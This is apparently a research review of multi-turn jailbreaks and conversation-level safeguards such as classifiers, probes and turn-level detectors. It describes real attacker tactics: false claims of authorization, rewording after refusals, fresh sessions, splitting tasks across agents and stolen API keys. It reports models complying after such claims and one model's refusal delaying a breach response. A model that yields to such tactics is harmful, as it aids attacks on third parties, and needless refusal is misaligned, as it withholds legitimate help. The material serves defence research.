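The second half of that prediction is hard to test, because conversations that contain a refusal differ in other ways from those that don't. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, ran automated five-turn attacks in seven languages on six models, most of them from the Llama family. The attacks succeeded in 54.7 per cent of conversations overall, but in only 6.6 per cent of those in which the model refused the first message. That refusal may have made later refusals more likely. But a model is also more likely to refuse the first message when it is especially strict about the subject, and it would then probably have resisted the later messages anyway.

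In an experiment, Kim and Kim gave untuned models five sample exchanges to imitate, two of which concerned safety. Llama answered 52 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions when those two contained a stock refusal, and 81 per cent when they contained only reasons. Mistral answered 49 and 72 per cent. Refusal wording in a model's input can therefore increase refusals without any training. However, these exchanges were demonstrations to copy, not a real conversation with a user.

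The best evidence on commercial models comes from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), which tested nine of them in August 2026. The main experiment used 60 questions that asked for a critical opinion about a class of institutions, such as which one is worst at admitting its mistakes. Jordan asked each question in three ways: directly, after a larger request on a different subject that was written to draw a refusal, and after a harmless factual question on the same subject. Two judge models from other companies had to agree that a reply complied. The table shows the change in compliance rate, in percentage points, compared with asking directly.

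| Model | After an unrelated refusal | After a harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +16.8 | −18.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.3 | −3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.7 | −6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −6.5 | −15.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −30.5 | −29.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | −23.8 | −17.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | −12.8 | −34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −25.8 | −24.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −11.8 | −10.5 |

An earlier refusal clearly lowered compliance in five models and raised it in two. The changes for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were too small to count as effects. The refusal may not have caused the drop in the five models, because a harmless question that the model answered lowered compliance about as much or more. Jordan did not test a harmless question on an unrelated subject, which would have separated the effect of a refusal from that of a change of subject.

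A second experiment in the same paper, more informative on this point, used requests from public benchmarks that a given model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. A harmless first question made little difference, but an earlier refusal of an unrelated request lowered compliance by about 5 to 28 points on all five models with at least 20 such requests. One of these was Opus 5, which had a net loss of only five requests out of 30. These estimates are rough because each request ran once per condition and the "unrelated" refused request came from the same broad category.

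Jordan proposes that a model keeps to the policy it stated when it refused. A model that declined because it would be guessing can still give a modest opinion without contradicting itself, but one that declined to write harmful instructions would contradict itself by writing a shorter set. This fits the finding that asking for less after a refusal raised compliance with opinion questions on four Anthropic models but did not significantly raise any model's compliance with the benchmark requests.

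A classifier that reads the conversation history can keep refusing because it processes the flagged text again at every turn. This is probably why Anthropic tells developers to reset the conversation. The company also notes that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal.

An earlier refusal probably makes the next one more likely on most models, though not all, and the evidence is thin. None of these experiments inserted a refusal into the middle of a long, escalating conversation, which is the case that matters most for multi-turn attacks.

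### A filter with and without memory

An example with invented numbers shows why a filter that scores messages separately misses gradual escalation. The filter gives each message a harm score between 0 and 1 and blocks any message that scores 0.6 or more. If a user's messages score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the filter blocks the third. If another user's messages score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, all five pass, although the last is far more harmful than the first.

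One remedy is to give the filter a memory. Let it keep a running total

Sₜ = 0.8 × Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ,

starting from zero, and block the conversation when the total reaches 0.8. The factor of 0.8 means that older messages gradually count for less. The second user's total now passes the limit at turn 4, but so does that of a toxicology lecturer who asks about poisons throughout and whose messages all score 0.3.

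| Turn | Escalating user: score | Running total | Lecturer: score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.89 |

A higher limit doesn't solve this, because no limit under this rule both lets the lecturer continue indefinitely and stops the escalating user within five turns. If every message scores c, the total approaches c / (1 − 0.8), or 5c. The lecturer's total approaches 1.5, so the limit would have to be at least 1.5. The escalating user's total is only 1.16 after turn 5, so that user would pass as well.

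The total discards the order of the scores, which is what distinguishes the two conversations. A filter could instead measure the rise from turn to turn, and the lecturer's scores don't rise. But a student who moves from the basics to detail would also produce rising scores. More accurate scores would help more than a better formula, because a classifier that recognized the lecturer's purpose would score those messages below 0.3.

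*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working defence built on a similar principle. A language model rates the risk of each message from 1 to 5. The system then adds points if, at the previous turn, it judged that the conversation showed malicious intent or that the model's reply might facilitate harm. These additions shrink as the current message's rating rises, reaching zero at 5. The system adds a further penalty when the combined score has not fallen over three consecutive turns. As the formula is written, three equal scores are enough, so a steady conversation like the lecturer's would incur the penalty. Depending on the final score, the model answers normally, answers under safety constraints or refuses.

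In tests on two small open models, more than 70 per cent of the multi-turn attacks could be detected only at the second turn or later. The share of harmless XSTest questions refused rose from 9.6 to 12.4 per cent on one model and from 16.0 to 18.8 per cent on the other. Ma and colleagues attribute most false positives to single words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process, rather than to the accumulation of risk. But XSTest consists of separate questions, so it can hardly measure how accumulation affects someone who spends an hour on a sensitive subject. The effect could be serious, because the system refuses every message after its first refusal. Ma and colleagues chose this rule because they think later messages are probably part of the same attack.

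### More turns or more tries

A rival explanation, argued in 2025, is that extra turns help mainly because they give the attacker more tries. Since replies vary by chance and with small changes in wording, a later message might succeed by luck, whatever the history. If each try has a probability p of success and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

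If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 41 per cent of the time. A five-turn attack could therefore appear about four times as effective as a single message even if the earlier turns had no effect on the model's later replies. Real attempts at the same goal are not independent, because some goals are hard however often one asks, so repetition usually helps less than this.

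To separate the two explanations, a test should compare a five-message conversation with five messages that each start a new conversation, using the same goals, model and standard of success. In an invented example, the five-message conversations succeed for 40 of 100 goals, the five separate messages for 35, and a single message for 10. Comparing 40 with 10 would suggest that the conversation history matters a great deal, but the fair comparison is 40 with 35, which would suggest that it matters only a little.

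The separate messages also have to make sense on their own. A late message in a conversation often refers back to earlier replies, and spelling out the reference may make the message more openly harmful. A third condition, with the same final message after an equally long, harmless history on another subject, would show whether the content of the history matters or only its length.

Many published comparisons don't meet this standard. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a higher attack success rate may come from better messages, better decisions about when to continue, or "simply a larger search budget". Singhania and colleagues found that, in English, models were on average 71 per cent more vulnerable after five turns than after one. But they counted a conversation as a success if any reply up to that point was unsafe, so their rate could not fall as the conversation went on.

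The results for circuit breakers have the same weakness. In earlier research, this defence reduced the success of several single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8 per cent, while the automated multi-turn attacks that Bullwinkel and colleagues ran succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time. Each multi-turn attack could use up to ten turns and ten retries, and the researchers did not always agree with the model that scored the results. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to the conversation history.

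Some evidence supports the repeated-tries explanation. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that about half of the attacker's messages in a successful conversation turned out to be unnecessary, which suggests that many early turns helped the attacker find an approach and did little to prepare the model. Repeating a request unchanged seems to achieve less. Jordan took prompts that a model had refused, excluding the clearly harmful ones, and sent each four more times in new conversations. Depending on the model, 2 to 15 per cent of these prompts drew both refusals and answers, or 22 to 35 per cent under a looser way of counting.

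*MultiBreak* (2026) provides evidence against the idea that repeated attempts fully explain why conversations succeed more often than single messages. It compared single messages with conversations of two to six turns on the same harmful goals, allowing one attempt at each, and the conversations still succeeded more often. In the five categories where single messages did worst, extending the exchange to six turns raised the success rate by up to 44.8 per cent. However, a different program had written the single messages, and they may simply have been worse. A six-turn conversation also gives the model six messages to answer, even though it counts as one attempt.

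Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed only the conversation history, so their measurements avoid the problem of extra tries. The measurements show that the history has an effect inside one small model, but they don't show how often it turns a refusal into an answer. Both explanations are probably partly right, with some turns helping the attacker search and others changing how the model interprets the next request. The relative size of the two effects in commercial models is unclear.

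## 2024 to 2026: how attackers adapted to refusals

An attacker whose request is refused can change the next one. Model providers and security firms have described real attackers doing this. Most of their cases involve cybercrime or espionage, where the same technical request may come from a criminal or from someone paid to test a company's defences. Academic researchers have mainly studied automated attackers, which try many variations and measure their progress.

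### Claims of permission

Models respond to a user's apparent intention but usually can't verify it, so many attackers claim a legitimate purpose. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The attacker then presented the task as part of a capture-the-flag competition, in which players break into practice systems. This time Gemini gave information that could help exploit the compromised system.

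State-sponsored groups have used the same approach in much larger operations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to target about 30 organizations. The operators claimed that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

The claim stays in the conversation, so a defender can compare it with the rest. It proves little on its own, because honest users say the same things. Google noted that the attacker's questions would have been harmless coming from a real competition participant. Repeated use of the claim is more informative, and according to another account from Google, this attacker kept using the competition story for several weeks, including for phishing.

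An attacker's claim can also conflict with the request it is meant to justify. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker told Claude the work was for a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. Claude objected when the attacker also wanted to hide the activity, because a legitimate tester needs to document it.

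Some attackers make their claim of authorization persist across sessions. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs recovered from attackers. One fraudster in the logs stored a general authorization in the model's memory so that it applied to every new session. The attacker no longer has to repeat the argument, but a provider can inspect the stored text.

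Refusing everyone who makes such claims would block many legitimate users. In July 2026 a cloud model's refusal to analyse forensic data delayed the AI company Hugging Face's response to a breach, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*. Providers can instead check the claim outside the conversation. Anthropic now sends some higher-risk dual-use requests through a verification programme for security professionals (Guru, Moix and Klein, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026).

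### Another try after a refusal

Trained refusals vary with wording and chance, so an attacker may get an answer by asking for the same thing in a different way. This typically appears as a refusal followed by a request with the same technical content but a new description or justification.

In one case from Cisco Talos, someone used a model to run a bulk-mail operation. The model first described the plan as close to phishing, and it kept its main objection when the user made a legal argument. It dropped the objection after the user claimed that the recipients were former customers. It also supplied an innocent explanation for the names of the address lists, although those names suggested that the addresses came from unrelated sources. A second reader could have found this contradiction from the conversation alone.

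Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that other attackers started a new session partway through a task. This removes the refusal and any incriminating earlier messages from the conversation history. A provider can still see that two sessions on one account concern the same files or targets. Starting a new session is weak evidence of an attack, because Anthropic recommends it after a classifier refusal.

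Attackers can also try to avoid the first refusal. The operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit for automated break-ins, described tasks in neutral terms, and Cisco Talos found little or no sign that models objected. This fits the evidence that models refuse partly in response to suggestive words. When a model acts as an agent, running commands as well as writing text, the commands may reveal more about the user's intent than the instructions do.

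Some attackers switch to another model when one refuses. One Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to persuade a model to probe applications on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work. In such a case, the first provider sees a series of refusals and then no more requests, just as it would if the refusals had deterred the attacker.

### Small steps and divided tasks

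The gradual approach avoids the abrupt rise that tends to draw a refusal, and its trace is the direction of the whole conversation.

A case in the logs from Cisco Talos shows why late detection may not be enough. The user asked for a tool to test how well a home network withstood floods of traffic. The model asked about the target and then helped. Later requests made it increasingly clear that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which probably belonged to other people. The model objected more and more strongly, but it had already delivered the basic tool. It is unclear from the logs whether the user revealed the aim slowly on purpose.

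An attacker can also divide the work so that no single conversation contains the whole aim. Refusals depend on what the model can see, and a harmless-looking part of a harmful project may have many legitimate uses. Hephaestus spread its operations over more than a dozen specialized agents, none of which had the full objective. The Chinese group that Anthropic investigated similarly gave separate instances of Claude tasks that looked legitimate in isolation.

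A filter that kept a complete record of each conversation could still miss this, so the useful evidence is in the account's overall activity. The Chinese group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, far faster than people could work, and was eventually detected because the activity was sustained. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing signals for long chains of autonomous actions as well as for particular attack techniques.

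Stolen credentials weaken these traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who worked for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacker's requests were mixed with the customers' own traffic, so Anthropic's account records described the customers instead of the hacker.

### Automated attackers and the value of feedback

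Attackers can also learn from refusals. A flat refusal, a cautious partial answer and a full answer show different degrees of progress, which a program can use to choose what to try next. In the usual research design, one model writes the messages and another, called the judge, scores the replies for harmfulness. Researchers have published many such attacks, which differ mainly in how they plan a conversation and revise its messages. These attacks tend to produce a series of closely related requests, including refused ones that the program then modifies.

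Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, tried to disrupt this process by making the feedback unreliable. Their defence works on the model's reply before the user receives it:

1. A rewriter, a small language model with about 4 billion parameters, rewords the reply so that it sounds more harmful but keeps its meaning.
2. Another model checks whether the original implies the new version and the new version implies the original.
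3. If the check fails, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.
4. The user, or the attacker's program, receives the reworded reply.

To train the rewriter, the researchers collected 17,988 moderately harmful replies and generated several versions of each. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored each version. The rewriter first learned to turn lower-scoring versions into higher-scoring ones with the same meaning. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train it to prefer the highest-scoring wording.

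The inflated scores can lead an automated attacker to mistake a harmless reply for a success and stop, or to continue from a message that achieved nothing.

The main test used 159 harmful goals and GPT-4o as the target. Gong and colleagues judged success by the model's original reply when the attack ended, so the rewriter could not distort the result. The last five rows of the table cover the attack that was hardest for D-Judge to stop.

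| Test | Attack success rate without defence | With D-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five multi-turn attacks | 58.3% | 8.6% |
| Hardest attack | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| Judge knows that replies may be reworded | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| Attacker continues after the highest score | 73.0% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, with a different scoring scale | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge, with that same scale | 59.8% | 25.3% |

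The best of ten other defences left attackers with an average success rate of 40.4 per cent. But part of D-Judge's advantage depends on attackers stopping too soon. Against the hardest attack, it lowered the success rate by 56 percentage points, but by 42 when the attacker kept going after the highest score.

Attack success also depends on the target model. Against GPT-5.4 with no added defence, the hardest attack succeeded for only 11.0 per cent of goals, a lower rate than against GPT-4o with D-Judge. Adding D-Judge to GPT-5.4 reduced the rate to 2.6 per cent.

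This protection would make replies worse and slower for ordinary users, because the system rewords every reply. GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. A language model grades that test, and the rewriter may have misled it too, so the real loss could be smaller. GPT-4's score on a test of following precise instructions hardly changed. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs an average of 1.5 attempts in a normal conversation. That adds about 3.2 seconds to a 400-token reply, not counting the check on meaning.

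A less visible drawback is the change of tone. The rewriter's instructions are to remove warnings and expressions of uncertainty and to use direct commands, so an answer about a medicine could reach a patient without its cautions. Human reviewers of a sample of 100 rewordings judged that 90 per cent of those the automatic check had accepted kept the same amount of actionable information, but that measure does not cover lost warnings. The approach also conflicts with safe completions, since it could remove their cautions.

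D-Judge's results are good evidence that the automated attacks tested depend heavily on feedback, and they support the view that many turns in such attacks serve as a search. But misleading feedback did not stop every attack, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is unlikely to work against prompts an attacker has prepared on another model. A human attacker is also harder to mislead, because the reply still means the same thing, and someone who asked for a program can see whether it works.

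### What the recovered logs show

The attackers in the Cisco Talos logs, which came from computers running Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, mostly judged their progress in that practical way. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Others claimed to own the target or described the work as a competition or a bug bounty. The analysts found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate deception. D-Judge would probably have done little against these attackers.

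Cisco Talos concluded that safeguards gave little protection, but its cases more strongly suggest that they were inconsistent. Models often demanded proof of authorization from one apparent novice. In 64 sessions with a Portuguese-speaking security tester, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website or build a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions with the same user, it accepted a brief claim of ownership and tested passwords against real systems.

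The logs also can't show how common each method is among attackers in general. A senior Talos researcher told Axios that the logs became available because their owners exposed them by mistake, so careful attackers are likely to be missing. The same applies to the Mexican case, which investigators discovered because the attacker's conversations were accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*. Cisco Talos chose its cases to illustrate a range of activity, and it doesn't give the total number of attackers or refusals. Some of the people in the logs may have had the authorization they claimed.

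The sample also includes only people who used coding tools, which keep records on the user's computer. Claims of permission are often plausible in cybersecurity. They may work less well for requests about biological weapons, where fewer users have a legitimate need for operational detail, but the logs contain no evidence on whether they do.

Providers' records have a different bias. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to classify. About 80 per cent had misused Claude Code, so the Talos logs' focus on coding tools may be fairly typical of cybercrime. But the study covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught, so neither it nor the Talos logs include attackers who protected their logs and avoided detection. The study classified what attackers did with the model but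 did not measure how they got past refusals.

Published case studies tend to cover unusual attacks. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable it found, not typical misuse. Even so, the skilled Chinese group relied on a false professional identity, as less capable attackers did. Such claims are therefore not limited to novices, though how often skilled attackers rely on them is unknown.

Attackers have little reason to use a more complicated method while a simple claim works, so the logs are weak evidence of what they would do against stricter safeguards. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously.

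## 2025 to mid-2026: safeguards that judge the whole conversation

When attackers claim permission or escalate slowly, the best evidence against them is often spread across several messages, so a safeguard has to check those messages together. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, still checked the user's input and the model's output separately. Their successor, from January 2026, checks each reply together with the conversation that led to it. By mid-2026, academic groups and a security company had built detectors specifically for multi-turn attacks.

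### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of which content to allow and which to block. Under Anthropic's rules, for example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The developers use the rules to generate many artificial training examples in varied forms. They add many harmless inputs and outputs to reduce false positives. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

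One classifier read the input, and another read the output as the model generated it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the two cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also increased computation by 23.7 per cent and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Outsiders found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty programme.

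Classifiers that judged inputs and outputs separately missed some attacks, because a reply can look innocent without the message that gave its words another meaning. In later tests, attackers got past the classifiers by splitting a harmful request into innocuous pieces for the model to reassemble, or by having the model disguise its answer. Such tricks often make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one of these attacks and to 49 per cent under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

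### From an exchange classifier to an ensemble

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built the successor. The researchers first replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the user's message before the model answers, then scores the reply in batches of tokens during generation, each time together with the preceding conversation. Without any special training, they let their standard input classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, read replies as well. This used about 50 per cent more computing than the older design, whose output classifier was a smaller model.

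To compare the designs, Anthropic paid red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that obtained more than five of the eight answers was a high-risk vulnerability.

The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by about half. This could be luck, since even the older rate would produce only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. But the time the attacks took also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four attacks on the older design answered all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to develop, by the red-teamers' own estimates.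 The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

The next change reduced the cost. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running a large classifier on every exchange wastes most of the work. In a cascade, a smaller classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the larger one. Because it doesn't refuse anything itself, it can be oversensitive without annoying users. Anthropic's small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If checking everything with the large classifier costs 1, the cascade therefore costs

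1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

Newer models and more efficient processing also helped cut the computing cost to less than a fifth of the original exchange classifier's. Red-teamers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as before. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail, but experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

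Probes made screening cheaper still, because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. At each token t, the probe takes the activations from every layer, ψₜ, and computes a weighted sum with learned weights w and a constant b:

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b.

A high z means the exchange looks harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

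Training a probe to judge unfinished replies is difficult because each training label applies to a whole exchange. If a harmful exchange opens harmlessly, ordinary training penalizes the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. The researchers therefore weighted each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's harm score, so that training concentrates on the highest-scoring positions. If one position scores −2 and another scores 3, the second gets more than 99 per cent of the weight. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a block. In deployment, the system uses a moving average that gives older scores less weight, like the running total in the earlier example.

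On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone missed about 1.4 per cent of attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Because the attacks had been recorded earlier, nobody had adapted them to the probe.

The final system combines these parts. A probe screens every exchange and passes on those that score above a threshold. A classifier based on Haiku 4.5 then reads them, and the decision depends on an ensemble score that combines both results:

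z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system blocks a reply when z is above 0 and the probe gives the exchange a score of 2. If the classifier's score is −1, z is 0.65 and the system blocks the reply. If the classifier's score is −4, a stronger sign that the exchange is harmless, z is −0.7 and the reply goes through.

Combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, apparently because their errors overlapped less. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same data they tested it on, which inflates the result, but the probe and classifier together did almost as well with equal weights.

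| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Refusals per ten million ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 3,800 |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 3,600 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5,000 |

Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. One vulnerability is again too few to rank the final system above the cascade. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate. This is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, but the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.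 The counts also include jailbreaks of every kind, so they don't show how well the system handles slow escalation.

Anthropic states that no red-teamer has found a universal jailbreak for the final system, which is true if a universal jailbreak has to work on all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues define the term as an attack that works on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk vulnerability was arguably universal by that definition, because it produced answers to at least six of the eight.

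### What the lower refusal rate amounts to

Anthropic puts the final system's refusal rate at 0.05 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for its first classifiers. For ten million harmless queries, refusals would fall from 38,000 to 5,000, a drop of 87 per cent. The probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic as suspicious, so the system refused fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges.

Much of that improvement did not come from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073 per cent of ordinary queries, or 7,300 in ten million. The final system refuses 2,300 fewer per ten million than this version, but more than either the exchange classifier or the cascade did. Its clearest advantage is that it needs less computation. At 3.5 per cent of the older design's overhead, it would add about 0.8 per cent to the computation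 needed to run the model, which fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 per cent.

The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic starting on 1 December 2025, during which the system ran in the background without affecting users. The figure includes every query the system would have refused, so the rate for harmless queries may be slightly lower. But it is an average over all queries, few of which are about dangerous chemistry, so working chemists and biologists probably get refusals much more often than once in 2,000 queries.

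### The turn that completes the harm

Anthropic's classifiers target a few weapons-related subjects, while most research detectors aim at multi-turn attacks more generally. *RedCoder* (2025), which tested attacks on models that write computer code, had already shown that a guardrail had almost no effect when it judged each exchange separately but gave partial protection when it read the whole conversation.

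A detector that reads everything still has to decide when to act. If it blocks too early, it turns away people with harmless questions, and if it waits too long, the attacker already has the answer. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, designed their detector, TurnGate, to find the earliest turn at which a reply would complete a harmful capability. In the notation used above, they ask at each turn whether the history hₜ, the message mₜ and the proposed reply rₜ together contain enough for a capable person to achieve a harmful goal g. The turn to block is

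t* = the smallest t at which (hₜ, mₜ, rₜ) is sufficient for g,

or infinity if the conversation never reaches that point. TurnGate reads the reply before the user does and either passes or blocks it. The reply matters because the same question can be safe if the model answers in general terms and dangerous if it supplies the missing detail.

To train and test TurnGate, the researchers built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset. They took 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each of two subjects, chemistry and cybersecurity, and generated 20 conversations from each request, which gave 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations. An automated attacker pursued the harmful goals, and a judge model marked the turn at which the attacker had enough to achieve its goal. A second model checked that the attacker had enough at that turn but not one turn earlier. The harmless conversations use much of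 the same technical vocabulary, so a detector can't rely on vocabulary alone.

TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It first learned from labelled turns. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for passing replies before t* and for blocking at t*, and penalized it for missing that turn or blocking a harmless conversation. It also penalized blocking a harmful conversation too early, though this penalty could be smaller for blocks closer to t*.

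The researchers kept all conversations from the same request in the same part of the data, so the test used goals that were absent from TurnGate's training data. The table gives the main results, and its last three columns break down the harmful conversations.

| Detector | Harmless conversations blocked | Missed | Blocked early | Blocked at the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |
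| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| Same model, trained on labels for whole conversations | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading messages and replies | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

TurnGate stopped 82 per cent of harmful conversations in time, but half of those blocks came before the turn it was supposed to find. Reinforcement learning cut the missed cases by 20 percentage points, and about two-thirds of that gain came from early blocks. Early blocks do no damage when the user is an attacker, but they suggest that TurnGate is partly detecting conversations that look like attacks, which is less precise than detecting when the information becomes sufficient.

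Of the two GPT-5.2 monitors, the one that read only the user's messages caught far more attacks than the one that also read the replies, although it blocked twice as many harmless conversations. This fits poorly with the argument that a detector needs to read the replies, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of reading them because the monitors also had different instructions. The first was asked whether the user's requests together served a malicious purpose, and the second whether the latest exchange produced harmful content. The question a monitor has to answer may therefore matter as much as the text it reads.

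TurnGate interrupted about one in six harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 16.6 per cent. This isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05 per cent, because Shen and colleagues chose harmless conversations that resemble attacks and counted conversations rather than single queries. In one example, a user asks three questions about the sociology of cross-border drug trafficking. Three rival detectors each blocked a different turn, while TurnGate let the whole conversation through. Still, people who regularly discuss such subjects would notice an error rate close to one in six.

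Versions trained and tested on a single subject did better, blocking 2.6 per cent of harmless conversations about chemistry and 7.1 per cent of those about cybersecurity. They did not transfer well to the other subject. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50 per cent of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21 per cent for one trained on cybersecurity. The version trained only on cybersecurity missed 41 per cent of the chemistry attacks, compared with 12 per cent for the one trained on chemistry, and blocked 26 per cent of harmless chemistry conversations. TurnGate has evidently learned something general about how attacks develop, but much of its performance depends on being trained on the subject.

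### Three signals without training

THRD, the system that adds evidence from earlier turns to the risk of the current message, needs no training at all. Ma and colleagues instead give a language model separate instructions for three judgments:

- **Immediate risk.** The model rates the current message from 1 to 5.
- **Cumulative intent.** It reads the conversation in order and looks for role-play set-ups, increasingly sensitive subjects and steps that together lead to a harmful goal.
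- **Help given by replies.** After some turns, it judges whether the reply that has just gone out could help someone cause harm.

THRD uses its judgment of a reply only at the next turn, so that judgment cannot stop the reply that completes an attack. TurnGate tries to withhold that reply. Ma and colleagues accept this limitation because one helpful reply rarely completes an attack and checking every reply before delivery would add overhead. THRD refuses when the final score is above 3.5 and answers under safety constraints when it is between 2 and 3.5. It therefore refuses a message rated 4 regardless of the history, but the history can determine the outcome for a message rated 3.

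The tests used two automated attacks on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Without a defence, the harder attack succeeded for 87 to 100 per cent of goals, depending on the model and the set of goals. With THRD, it succeeded for 0.2 to 4 per cent. With two earlier defences, it succeeded for 17.5 to 86 per cent, but these were not strong competitors because they were designed for single messages and Ma and colleagues applied them at every turn. On Llama, one of them, SAGE, also refused 99.6 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions, while THRD refused 18.8 per cent.

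All three judgments contributed to the result. In the hardest test on Llama, removing the rating of immediate risk raised the attack success rate from 1.6 per cent to about 25 per cent. Removing the analysis of intent raised it to 26 per cent, and removing the check on replies raised it to 17 per cent. When the system could recover after a refusal instead of refusing everything that followed, the rate was 5.2 per cent. Most of THRD's protection therefore doesn't depend on permanent refusal, which a provider could relax with a moderate loss of safety.

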